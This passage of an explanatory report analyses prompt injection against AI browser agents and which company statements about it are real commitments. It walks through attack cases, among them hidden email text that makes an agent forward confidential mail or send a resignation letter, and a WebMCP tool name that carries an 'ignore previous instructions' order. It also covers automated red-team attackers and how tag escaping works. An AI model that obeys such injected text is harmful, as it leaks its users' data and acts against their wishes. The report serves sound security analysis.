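# What AI companies have committed themselves to by acknowledging prompt injection

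## What prompt injection is and why no company promises to eliminate it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An attacker plants instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them instead of its user's. Security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when the text comes from third-party content such as a web page, an email or a file. Indirect prompt injection is a central security problem for makers of AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. A browser agent, for instance, reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for its user, often in accounts the user is already logged in to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer such agents and acknowledge that the problem remains unsolved.

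### One email, step by step

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explained prompt injection in November 2025 with an example. A user asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One message looks like an enquiry from a vendor. It also contains white text that the user cannot see but the model can read. The hidden text is an instruction to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. If the attack works, the model treats the instruction as part of its task. It forwards the emails and then drafts the replies, so the user gets what they asked for and has no obvious reason to look further.

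In this example, the user had given the agent the ability to read and send mail. The attacker used that ability by writing to an address that anyone can write to, without guessing a password or exploiting a bug in the mail program. The user's data ends up in a place the attacker controls, which security engineers call exfiltration.

The kind of attack in Anthropic's invented vendor example also works on real products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case from the company's own testing of Atlas, the browser it offered at the time. OpenAI's test program had planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across that email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

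### Why the model cannot reliably tell an order from a document

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes which token is likely to come next, appends it, and repeats. The model's only input is this sequence, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and the emails as the agent opens them. The model acts through the same process. To forward a message, it writes a short piece of text in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries out the command. The user's "draft replies" and the attacker's "forward these first" therefore enter the same computation, and nothing in it enforces the priority of one over the other.

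Developers try to mark the difference between instructions and data. They can wrap an email in tags and tell the model that everything between the tags is data, and they can train it to give priority to the user's words. Both measures help, but the tags are tokens like the rest of the text, and training produces a tendency that a well-worded email may still overcome.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains why prompt injection differs from older security holes. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, wrote it in December 2025 after noticing that experienced web engineers kept mistaking prompt injection for a flaw they already knew how to fix.

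That flaw is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website builds a query by pasting whatever a visitor typed into the middle of a command. A visitor who types a quotation mark and then a command of their own can get the database to run it, and may be able to steal the whole customer table. Parameterised queries fix this. The programmer sends the database a command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database engine then treats the text as a value, whatever it contains, and never as a command.

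A prompt has no separate slot for data. A database engine is designed to treat instructions and data differently, but inside a language model, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training the model to prefer instructions, or highlighting the data for it, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He says there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as properly as SQL injection. This is an engineer's judgement about current models, and it does not rule out a future model with a separate channel for instructions.

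He instead compares prompt injection to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so its owners should expect it to be confused and limit the damage in advance. He tells buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims to stop prompt injection. He fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which engineers first described in the 1990s. Few websites had protected themselves by the time attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults spread.

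OpenAI makes a similar forecast by comparing prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which nobody expects to eliminate. Vigilance is the natural response to scams, and most of OpenAI's post is about finding new attacks sooner and retraining the model on them. But if the model is a deputy that anyone can confuse, the natural response is to give it less authority. David C extends this reasoning to conclude that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

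### A short history, and the difference from jailbreaking

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in a blog post of 12 September 2022. *Not what you've signed up for*, a paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, described the indirect form in February 2023, when companies were starting to connect language models to search engines and other sources of outside text.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and words a request to get something the model's maker trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never have had an account with the company. The company can suspend a customer who keeps trying to jailbreak its model, but it can't suspend a stranger who sends its customer a malicious email. Using the product as intended doesn't protect the customer either, because the attack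 can arrive in the very email they ask an agent to answer.

### Why browser agents raise the stakes

A chatbot that summarises a poisoned document may produce a bad summary, but a browser agent can do much more harm, partly because it reads so much. Anthropic says that any web page, embedded document, advertisement or dynamically loaded script could carry malicious instructions, and OpenAI adds calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and social media posts. Even a site with an honest owner can host an attack, because visitors write the reviews and advertisers supply the ads.

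The agent can also do most of what its user can do. OpenAI lists possible damage that includes forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting files in the cloud. In the slides *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, Microsoft engineer Huang (2025) assumes that an agent inherits the user's identity from the browser, may hold browsing history and payment details, and can see several websites at once.

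That last ability undoes one of the web's oldest protections, the same-origin policy (an origin is, roughly, a site's address). Under this policy, a browser stops a script on one site from reading what the user has open on another, so a recipe blog cannot read the webmail in the next tab. Chrome reinforces the policy with Site Isolation, which keeps pages from different sites in separate processes. An agent has to cross these boundaries to be useful. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, gives the example of collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. He concedes that an unrestricted agent, once compromised, in effect bypasses Site Isolation.

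OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for one of its earlier agents, gives an example. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and gives it access to their calendar and email. During its research, the agent encounters a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to the attacker's website. A script on a restaurant page could not have read Gmail, but the agent can because it visits both sites as the user.

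Newer features also let the agent read content without the user deciding each time to allow it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, since 25 August 2026 subscribers to some paid plans have been able to set a task to start automatically whenever a new Gmail message arrives. Actions that need approval still wait for the user, but unless the user has narrowed the trigger, anyone who emails them can start the task.

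### Two kinds of defence, and what a promise would cost

Companies defend their agents in two ways. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out. Examples include training and classifiers, which are separate models that label content or actions as suspicious or safe. A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output. If the developer has removed the agent's ability to send email, no wording can make it send one. But the rule blocks only the actions it specifies, so an agent that cannot send email may still be able to type a secret into a web form.

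Google applied this distinction in June 2026, when it advised outside developers on WebMCP, a feature being trialed in Chrome 149. WebMCP lets a website present its buttons and forms to an agent as named tools and declare what each is for, so that the agent need not guess (Google, 2026). Those declarations are text from a stranger. Huang's slides include a tool called "get_weather" whose name field also carries an order to ignore previous instructions and hand over the user's location. A tool's output can be just as dangerous, for instance when an honest shop passes along a customer's comment that contains an injected instruction.

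In its security guidance for WebMCP, Google (2026) tells developers that models treat all text as a single sequence of tokens, and that their probabilistic nature makes it "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself". This admission applies only to the model itself, and several of Google's recommendations concern protections outside it. Google recommends that developers reject any tool response above a set length, confine the agent to the sites the task requires, and assume that a tool changes something, and so needs the user's confirmation, unless its description clearly indicates otherwise.

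Google's probabilistic recommendations run into the same difficulty. One is spotlighting, which means marking untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. A developer can put the text between tags, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can include it in the message, so that whatever follows appears to be outside the untrusted text. For riskier cases, Google therefore suggests Base64, which encodes the text as a string of letters and digits. This makes the text about a third longer, but any tag the attacker wrote is no longer recognisable. The model must still decode the text to use it, and the protection is then a sentence in the prompt telling it not to obey what it finds. Google's division of its recommendations into deterministic and probabilistic is also a little generous. Its deterministic guardrails include an instruction to the model to heed a label saying that a tool's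 content is untrusted. Software can attach the label reliably, but whether the model heeds it is probabilistic.

David C relays a much stricter rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. In Anthropic's example, an agent that had read a stranger's email could then do nothing in the mailbox, because the stranger has no privileges there. The attack would fail, but the agent also couldn't complete its task, because it could no longer save a draft.

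This is, I think it fair to say, the real reason for the missing promise.

To guarantee an end to prompt injection, a company would have to either give its model a property that nobody yet knows how to build in or remove the agent's abilities that customers pay for. Good test results do not change this, because a test covers only the attacks that someone thought to include. In 2026, Anthropic measured no successful attacks on several of its models with all safeguards running, but it still called prompt injection "a moving target" in the same announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

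### The products and their status in autumn 2026

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, launched its Comet browser in July 2025 for subscribers paying $200 a month and opened it to everyone that October, according to Rambler's *Для iPhone выпустили полноценный ИИ-браузер от Perplexity*. Comet runs on Windows, macOS and Android, and since March 2026 on iPhones and iPads. According to Punto Informatico's *Perplexity Comet*, the agent on Apple's mobile devices works in a virtual browser in the cloud, and Comet, with permission, sends that browser the user's cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in. Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, reported in September that Perplexity now charges "Computer credits" when the agent controls the browser. The company still maintains Comet, and Cubbins (2026) covered a new version in October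 in *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*.

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several assistants. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with a company's email and documents, went on general sale to large businesses in November 2023. A Copilot Mode for the Edge browser followed in July 2025.

Google released Gemini in Chrome to desktop users in the United States in September 2025. It announced the British desktop release in July 2026 (Dsilva, 2026, *We’re expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in the U.K*) and extended the assistant to all Android users in the United States a month later (Dsilva, 2026, *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*). Only AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers there get auto browse, which carries out tasks. Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can also use auto browse and, with the user's permission, their logged-in accounts and saved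 passwords (Google, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*).

Anthropic first piloted its Claude in Chrome extension in August 2025. It opened a beta to Max plan subscribers in November and, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, to all paying customers on 18 December. The extension became generally available in 2026, and with that release Claude stopped needing the user's approval for every action. A classifier now checks each action against the original request, and users who prefer to approve actions themselves can turn the automatic mode off.

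OpenAI's line-up has changed the most. The company released Operator, a browser agent running in the cloud, as a research preview in January 2025 (Willison, 2025), folded it into ChatGPT agent that July, and has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent as well. In October 2025 it released Atlas, a full browser with an agent inside. Nine months later, The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported that OpenAI was discontinuing it. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension.

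OpenAI has announced that it is retiring Atlas, but it still offers agents that can use a browser. ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that OpenAI introduced on the day of that announcement, has its own browser in the cloud. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that this browser does not use the log-ins on the user's own machine, though it keeps the sessions that a user opens in it for later tasks. OpenAI's browser extension works inside the user's everyday browser, and on 31 August OpenAI announced that it now also supports Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi. OpenAI's best-known statement on prompt injection, that it is unlikely ever to be fully solved, comes from a post about Atlas. Anyone checking what OpenAI has done since must look at several successors, which do not all expose the same accounts to a hijacked agent.

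## Which company statements are promises

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote in a post that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reported the admission in Fortune the next day. It deserved the attention, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to doing anything. A few other sentences in the same post contain small commitments that readers can hold the company to.

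### Four kinds of sentence

A description reports how things stand or what a company has already done. A forecast is about what will happen, whether or not the company acts. An aim names something the company wants without fixing what would count as getting it. An undertaking is specific enough that an outsider could check whether the company kept it. (Advice to users fills a good part of many of these posts. It fits none of the four kinds, since it asks something of the reader.)

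A company can break its word only if it has made a promise. If it gets a description or forecast wrong, or falls short of an aim, it has not broken its word. Promises vary greatly in strength, depending on what the company promised, by when, on what condition, and who decides whether it has delivered.

Suppose a company said it would notify customers within three days of confirming that an injected instruction had moved their data. The action and the deadline are clear, so a customer notified after two weeks would have good reason to complain. But the three days start only when the company confirms this, and the company decides when to do so. Few actual commitments on prompt injection are even this strong.

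A statement's grammar doesn't help much in identifying promises. Companies often write "we will" before an aim, and one of Anthropic's most important undertakings looks like a plain description.

### OpenAI's post of 22 December 2025

Two months after launching Atlas, OpenAI published the post to announce a security update to the browser's agent, and most of the post's descriptions concern that update. OpenAI's automated attacker had found a new class of attacks, and the company had trained a new version of the model against them, which it said it had already rolled out to every Atlas user. Outsiders can do little to test this. OpenAI's claim to be "discovering novel attack strategies internally before they show up in the wild" is even harder to test, because that would require both OpenAI's private list of attacks and a complete record of everyone else's.

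The sentence about never fully solving the problem is a forecast, not a promise, because it would be at least as likely to come true if OpenAI stopped all work on prompt injection. In practice it affects expectations, since OpenAI can say after any later attack that it had warned people. The Decoder, an AI news site, made a similar objection to OpenAI's comparison with scams. It argued that users can learn to recognise a scam, but only OpenAI can fix a technical flaw in its own product, so the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. That is a fair criticism of the comparison but a little unfair to the post, which is mostly about OpenAI's own work. The forecast itself is not much disputed. David C of the NCSC, who has no commercial interest in a browser, holds nearly the same view.

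OpenAI also made a more optimistic forecast, that its cycle of finding attacks and retraining "can continue to materially reduce real-world risk over time". But it gave no attack success rate for the old model or the new one, so outsiders can't tell what level the risk is supposed to fall from. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan that this kind of testing catches obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic".

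OpenAI says it wants users to trust its agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". No test measures whether it has met this goal. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had used almost the same phrase in October. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) pointed out that he would lend a friend his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, and an AI system faces none. An agent that made no more mistakes than a careful friend would therefore still lack one of the reasons for trusting the friend.

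The firmest-sounding statement in OpenAI's post is that hardening against prompt injection is "a long-term commitment and one of our top priorities". This is an aim that can't be measured, because OpenAI named no budget, target or date. The goal of making Atlas "meaningfully more secure with every iteration" is closer to measurable, since outsiders could compare versions if OpenAI published results for each. However, OpenAI did not promise to publish them, and there will be no more versions of Atlas.

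That leaves two sentences about publishing. OpenAI said it would "share what we can with the broader community", which leaves the whole choice to OpenAI. It also closed the post with "We'll be sharing more on this work soon." This is an undertaking, though a weak one:

- What OpenAI promises is "more", so a post of any length on any part of the work would do.
- "Soon" has no last day.
- OpenAI attached no condition.
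- Anyone can see whether a post has appeared, so OpenAI is not the only judge.

OpenAI could have broken this undertaking only by falling silent.

### What OpenAI said when it launched Atlas

OpenAI acknowledged this when it launched Atlas. Its launch post of 21 October, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), forecast that "our safeguards will not stop every attack". People who turned on agent mode saw a notice, reproduced in Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025), that there is "always some risk" of attackers breaking the safeguards, reaching the user's data or acting as the user on logged-in sites. The help page included the line "These efforts don't eliminate every risk", which Willison quoted on launch day in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

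Willison complained that OpenAI had admitted the risk without explaining its defences. The launch post referred readers to an earlier agent's system card (the developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards) for most of that explanation. Stuckey answered on X a day later, listing the defences and calling prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", a description Fortune (2025) also reported.

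Some descriptions in the launch post are more useful than a stated goal because a user can test them. OpenAI wrote that the agent cannot run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and that on certain sensitive sites it will pause to make sure the user is watching. Willison tested the pause on GitHub and on an online bank, and Atlas kept working after he had switched to another application. His trial doesn't settle whether the pause works as described, because OpenAI had not listed the "specific sensitive sites", and Stuckey had described a pause when the user leaves the tab, which may not be the same as leaving the application.

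One sentence in the launch post is worded as a promise. OpenAI wrote that it would "continually monitor and patch any vulnerabilities that we discover". It gave no deadline, and outsiders can't check whether it patches a flaw it has discovered unless they reported the flaw themselves and can try the attack again later. OpenAI also did not say whether the promise would continue after Atlas. The post's roadmap lists separate profiles, better developer tools and ways for developers to get their apps noticed, but no further safeguard against prompt injection.

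OpenAI went a little further on 7 November in *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), which describes the attack as a "hard, open problem" and adds that the company had not yet seen attackers adopt it on a significant scale. The post also contains three promises to publish. Two are loose promises of more technical detail on its protections in later posts and of updates as the company learns more. The third is for "a report we will publish soon" on how OpenAI detects whether an AI's traffic to the internet would give away information from the user's conversation. "Soon" is as vague here as in December, but the report's subject is definite, so an outsider knows what to look for.

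Two later posts may keep these promises. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) covers data leaking through web addresses, the subject OpenAI had named in November. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (11 March 2026), OpenAI reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. That is a description based on what OpenAI calls "our experience", which outsiders do not share.

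OpenAI's standing page for the general public, the undated *Understanding prompt injections*, is milder than the November post of the same title. It calls prompt injection "an evolving security challenge", whereas the post called it a hard, open problem, and it omits the post's promises to publish. It still warns that following its advice "may not prevent every prompt injection". The page gives readers a fair idea of the risk but makes no commitments they could hold OpenAI to.

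### Lockdown Mode and the risk labels

On 13 February 2026 OpenAI announced two measures and made a commitment about each. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts or disables features an attacker could use to extract data. OpenAI first offered it only on its enterprise, education and healthcare plans, but wrote, "We plan to make Lockdown Mode available to consumers in the coming months."

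"Plan" is a cautious verb, but this is among the best commitments any of the companies has made. It specifies a feature and who will get it, and it has no conditions. Anyone with a personal account can check the settings for the feature. The weak point is the deadline. Most people would accept three months as "the coming months" and few would accept eighteen, but OpenAI didn't specify a limit. It turned out not to need the leeway. On 4 June it added a note to the post saying that the rollout to personal accounts was under way.

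Between February and June, OpenAI changed its account of who needs Lockdown Mode. In February it said the setting was for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives, and that most people did not need it. In its June note, it described the setting as suitable for people with higher security needs and for times when a user will give up some functions for stricter protection. OpenAI did not say why it widened the group. Both statements are descriptions, or perhaps recommendations, rather than promises.

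The promise about labels is much weaker. OpenAI marks certain features "Elevated Risk", and it wrote that it would remove the label "once we determine that security advances have sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". It gave no date and no threshold for sufficient mitigation, and OpenAI itself decides when the condition is met. Whether a feature still has the label presumably reflects OpenAI's current judgement of the risk. OpenAI would break its word if it removed the label without judging the risk low enough, or if it made that judgement and kept the label, but only OpenAI would know. It also reserved the right to change which features carry the label, so removing it would not prove that the company thinks it has dealt with the risk.

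OpenAI could fix most of this by publishing a threshold, for instance the test a feature must pass and the highest attack success rate allowed. Outsiders could then at least compare the removal with the test result.

The same post contains an acknowledgement that has received less attention than the one in December. OpenAI wrote that some network-related features carry risks that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". The statement refers to the industry's mitigations, although the features are in OpenAI's own products, which are already on sale.

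### Anthropic's condition for general release

Anthropic made its most consequential commitment in August 2025, when it opened its Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, dated 25 August, states that "some vulnerabilities remain to be fixed" before the company can make the extension generally available. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025) quoted the statement two days later, when the product was still called Claude for Chrome. Although the statement reads as a description of unfinished work, it sets a condition on Anthropic's own conduct, because a general release without the fixes would have contradicted it.

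The general release triggers the condition, but it is less clear what Anthropic had to do first. It did not list the vulnerabilities, so outsiders could not check whether each one was fixed, and Anthropic itself would decide when enough of them were gone. It was more specific about wanting to consider a broader range of attacks and learn how to get the success rates in its own tests "much closer to zero" before making the extension "more widely available". This is only an aim, since Anthropic wrote "we want" and set no number, but it had published the rates at the time, so later results can be compared with them.

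The difference between those two triggers mattered. The extension had been available to every paying customer since December 2025. The general release came on 26 August 2026, according to Anthropic's blog index, and was also for every paid plan. By the time the condition took effect, everyone it might have protected by withholding the extension had been able to install it for eight months. The general release only changed the name of the stage and added the automatic mode. The protection offered by a condition tied to a label such as "generally available" depends on how the company uses the label.

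In the announcement, Anthropic referred back to the pilot and wrote that its improved defences "give us the confidence" to release the extension. It supported this with test results but did not say what had happened to the vulnerabilities of 2025. It also said that it was "working to mitigate" the few attacks that still succeeded, which is an aim without a date.

Anthropic made its other main promise in the post that accompanied the November 2025 beta: "We will continue to publish our progress transparently". The stated purpose was to help customers make informed decisions and to encourage other companies to invest in the problem. The promise is unconditional, and anyone can look for the publications. It sets no timetable, although "continue" suggests more than one further post. "Transparently" is harder to interpret. If a company published a rate every few months but changed the test each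 time, readers could not see whether it had made progress. Given the stated purpose, keeping the promise ought to mean publishing results that customers can compare over time, including the bad ones.

Anthropic was frank about the risk when it made this promise, writing that prompt injection is "far from a solved problem" and that no browser agent is immune. It added that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". None of the companies comes closer to setting a standard, but Anthropic did not say what rate would be low enough. It says it aims for a future in which agents handle high-value tasks "without significant prompt injection risk", but it does not quantify "significant".

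### Google's two audiences

Google has described the same defences to security specialists and to corporate buyers in different tones. In a piece for the specialists on 8 December 2025, Parker, of the Chrome security team, called indirect prompt injection an "open challenge" and said that Google was investing in several layers of defence to make it "difficult and costly" for attackers to cause harm. This is a modest and sensible aim, but he did not say how difficult or how costly.

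Berschadski (2026) wrote *Future Mode Part 2* for buyers on 4 August. He is a director of product management for Chrome Enterprise, the version of the browser that Google sells to companies. He presented the architecture as protection from "emerging threats like indirect prompt injection" and did not say that the problem remains open. He also wrote that Google runs automated attacks against Chrome to make sure its defences are "ironclad".

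Both men described the User Alignment Critic, a second model that checks each action the agent proposes. According to Berschadski, if an attack tries to hijack the agent, the Critic "vetoes the action instantly". Parker had earlier written, almost as confidently, that the Critic will veto an action that does not serve the user's goal. But the Critic is also a model built with Gemini, and Google told developers in June 2026 that nobody can guarantee safety inside a model. The Critic does not see raw web content, which removes the most direct way of fooling it. That is a reason to expect it to work often, but Berschadski described the veto without that qualification.

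Parker and Berschadski differ most plainly in how they describe the agent stopping for the user's approval. In a December security post, Parker wrote that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a message or another consequential step. The following August, Berschadski wrote that Chrome requires "explicit human approval before any high-stakes action". A buyer who read only the August page could reasonably take this for a guarantee, and would not learn that an engineer had earlier described it as an attempt.

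Cyber Security 360's *Con l'architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa* draws on two Google texts and mixes them up. It reports that Google admitted, in the document promoting its enterprise product, that nobody yet knows how to solve indirect prompt injection. The admission is in Parker's text, not in Berschadski's, which promotes the product.

Parker's post also shows that a company may describe a design it has not fully built into its product. He described Chrome as keeping two lists of sites for each task, one that the agent may read and one on which it may also act. Several paragraphs later he added that Google had "initially implemented a simpler version" that tracks only the second list. He said that Google would tune the system, but he gave no date for the full design and did not quite promise to ship it.

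Google's clearest commitment is to pay outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries. Berschadski repeated the offer in August with the word "verified" added. The condition is fairly specific and the programme has written rules, but Google decides whether a report qualifies, and "up to" sets a maximum payment without a minimum.

Companies that use the words "commitment" or "committed" are often promising very little. OpenAI used "commitment" for a priority but gave no way to measure it, and Anthropic said it was "committed to investing in defenses". Parker wrote that Google remains "committed to continuous innovation", and Berschadski put the heading "Our commitment to agentic security" above a paragraph about measures Google had already taken. By contrast, the statement about offering Lockdown Mode to consumers, which anyone could check,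 was worded as "we plan".

### Perplexity, Brave and Microsoft

Perplexity's statement is narrower than any of these. After Brave, a rival browser maker, disclosed a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's head of communications, Jesse Dwyer, wrote to a reporter that the company had fixed it. TechCrunch's *Anthropic launches a Claude AI agent that lives in Chrome* reported this in one sentence. Dwyer described one repair, which Brave could test by running its attack again, and did not say whether the next attack would work.

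In a follow-up that Willison quoted in October 2025, Brave called indirect prompt injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". This too is a description rather than a promise. Brave has a commercial interest in its rivals' weaknesses, but its claim is consistent with what those rivals say about themselves. Perplexity may well have fixed the vulnerability that Brave found, and Brave could still be right about the category, so a company's statement that it fixed one vulnerability is weak evidence that its product is safe from others.

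Huang's slides on WebMCP are a Microsoft engineer's analysis of a technology that several companies may use, so a customer could not cite them as a promise about Copilot.

### The statements side by side

For each description, the last column of the table shows how it could be tested, if it can be. A forecast does not commit the company to anything.

| Company | Date | Words | Kind | What would count as keeping it |
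|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 August 2025 | "some vulnerabilities remain to be fixed" | Undertaking, conditional | Repairs before general release; Anthropic did not list them |
| Perplexity, via TechCrunch | August 2025 | Reported in paraphrase: the flaw in Comet is fixed | Description | Brave's original attack no longer works |
| OpenAI | 21 October 2025 | "will not stop every attack" | Forecast | Nothing to keep |
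| OpenAI | 21 October 2025 | "continually monitor and patch" | Weak undertaking | Repairs to known flaws; only people who reported one can check |
| Brave, via Willison | October 2025 | "a systemic challenge" | Description | Attacks work on many makers' browsers |
| OpenAI's Stuckey, via Willison | 22 October 2025 | "a frontier, unsolved security problem" | Description | Nothing to keep |
| OpenAI | 7 November 2025 | "a report we will publish soon" | Undertaking | A publication on how OpenAI detects outgoing data |
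| Anthropic | November 2025 | "continue to publish our progress transparently" | Undertaking | Repeated results that readers can compare, good or bad |
| Google, Parker | 8 December 2025 | "difficult and costly" | Aim | No measure |
| Google, Parker | 8 December 2025 | "up to $20,000" | Undertaking | Payment for breaches that qualify; Google judges |
| OpenAI | 22 December 2025 | "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" | Forecast | Nothing to keep |
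| OpenAI | 22 December 2025 | "a long-term commitment" | Aim | No measure |
| OpenAI | 22 December 2025 | "sharing more on this work soon" | Weak undertaking | Any further post on the subject within a reasonable time |
| OpenAI | 13 February 2026 | "available to consumers in the coming months" | Undertaking | Lockdown Mode in personal accounts within months |
| OpenAI | 13 February 2026 | "once we determine" | Undertaking, self-judged | Removal of the risk label when OpenAI finds the risk low enough |
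| Google, Berschadski | 4 August 2026 | "vetoes the action instantly" | Description | The Critic stops every hijacked action; one failure refutes it |
| Anthropic | 26 August 2026 | "give us the confidence" | Description | Nothing to keep; the published tests are the evidence |

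## Training the model and screening what it reads

Most of the safeguards companies announced alongside these statements are probabilistic. The companies train the model to ignore injected instructions, mark outside text so the model can tell where it came from, and run classifiers over what the model reads and does. How much each measure lowers the risk depends on how hard the attacker tries, so a company that wants to measure the effect has to make a serious effort to break the safeguards itself.

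### OpenAI's automated attacker

Red teaming is when a company attacks its own system to find weaknesses. In December 2025, OpenAI described a language model it had trained to red-team the Atlas agent, which people at the company were already doing by hand. OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

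The attacker starts with a harmful goal, such as getting the agent to send an email or move money. It writes a candidate injection and passes it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the browser agent would reason and act after reading it. The attacker uses the record to rewrite the injection and runs the simulation again, repeating this several times before it settles on a final version.

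OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the attacks it cared about take many steps, and their success or failure is clear only at the end. Earlier automated testing had mostly found small failures, such as a model printing a set phrase or making one wrong tool call. OpenAI says its attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

This process produced the email that made the Atlas agent send a resignation letter instead of an out-of-office reply. The similarity between the two tasks may have helped the attack, since both involve writing a short, formal message about being away from work or leaving it.

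Without the simulator's record, an attacker learns very little from a failed attack. A stranger who emails an agent and gets no result can't tell whether the agent skipped the email or recognized the attack. OpenAI's attacker can read which phrase the agent treated as suspicious and change it. OpenAI does not show users its models' full reasoning, so outsiders lack this information, and OpenAI counts on this "asymmetric advantage" to find attacks before they do.

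Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, measured a similar advantage on Google's models. They gave an automated attacker up to 150 tries per scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% of scenarios when the attacker could not see its reasoning and in 61% when the attacker could. The stronger Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 100% and 92%. Hiding the reasoning helps the defender, but the attacker still beat Gemini 3.8 Flash in more than a quarter of scenarios without seeing it.

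OpenAI calls the next stage a rapid response loop. When the attacker finds a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed against it, a method called adversarial training. Its engineers also use the records to improve parts outside the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context. If they see outsiders using a technique, they can reproduce it inside the loop.

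A buyer of an adversarially trained model can be confident that it was trained on certain attacks and now usually ignores them. Only testing can show how well it resists an email that uses a different kind of attack.

In its December post, OpenAI did not report success rates, how many attacks its program had found, how closely the simulator matched the real browser, or whether the retrained agent had become worse at ordinary work. The last omission matters because an agent that ignored everything in every email would resist any injection there but could not handle mail.

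### Anthropic's training and its two checkpoints

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. It exposes Claude to simulated web content containing injections and rewards it for recognising and refusing them, including those that sound official or urgent. Anthropic's description is shorter than OpenAI's and does not cover where the injections come from or how often Anthropic replaces them.

Anthropic has also added two checks around the model. In the first, classifiers scan all untrusted content entering the model's context for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive page elements. When the classifiers flag something, a further intervention guides Claude's behaviour, so the outcome still depends partly on how Claude responds.

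Such safeguards vary widely in quality. In Anthropic's November 2025 tests, the Chrome extension's original safeguards cut the attack success rate by less than a quarter, while the improved ones cut it by four-fifths or more. A buyer who knew only that the product had a classifier could not have known which safeguards they were getting.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* explains that the second checkpoint reviews every action before it runs. If it finds a risk, it blocks the action or pauses it for the user's approval. This can catch an attack that the content scan missed. In Anthropic's example of the vendor's email, the user asked only for draft replies, so forwarding confidential messages to an unknown address doesn't fit the request, however innocently the email words the instruction. A harmful action is harder to recognize when it resembles the task, for instance when an injection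 only adds a recipient to a reply the user asked for.

This help page calls the check a classifier in one passage, but says in others that Claude screens its own actions. If Claude does review its own actions, wording that misleads it while it plans an action might also mislead it during the review. Chrome's User Alignment Critic, by contrast, is a separate model that receives no raw web content. Anthropic's automatic check also slightly reduces privacy, because it can access the latest screenshot and Anthropic can keep a copy.

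Anthropic's security researchers also attack the browser agent by hand, and the company takes part in outside competitions. In November 2025 it wrote that human researchers "consistently outperform" automated systems at finding creative attacks. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence then, but OpenAI has since reported a test with the opposite result.

### Spotlighting and detectors at Google and Microsoft

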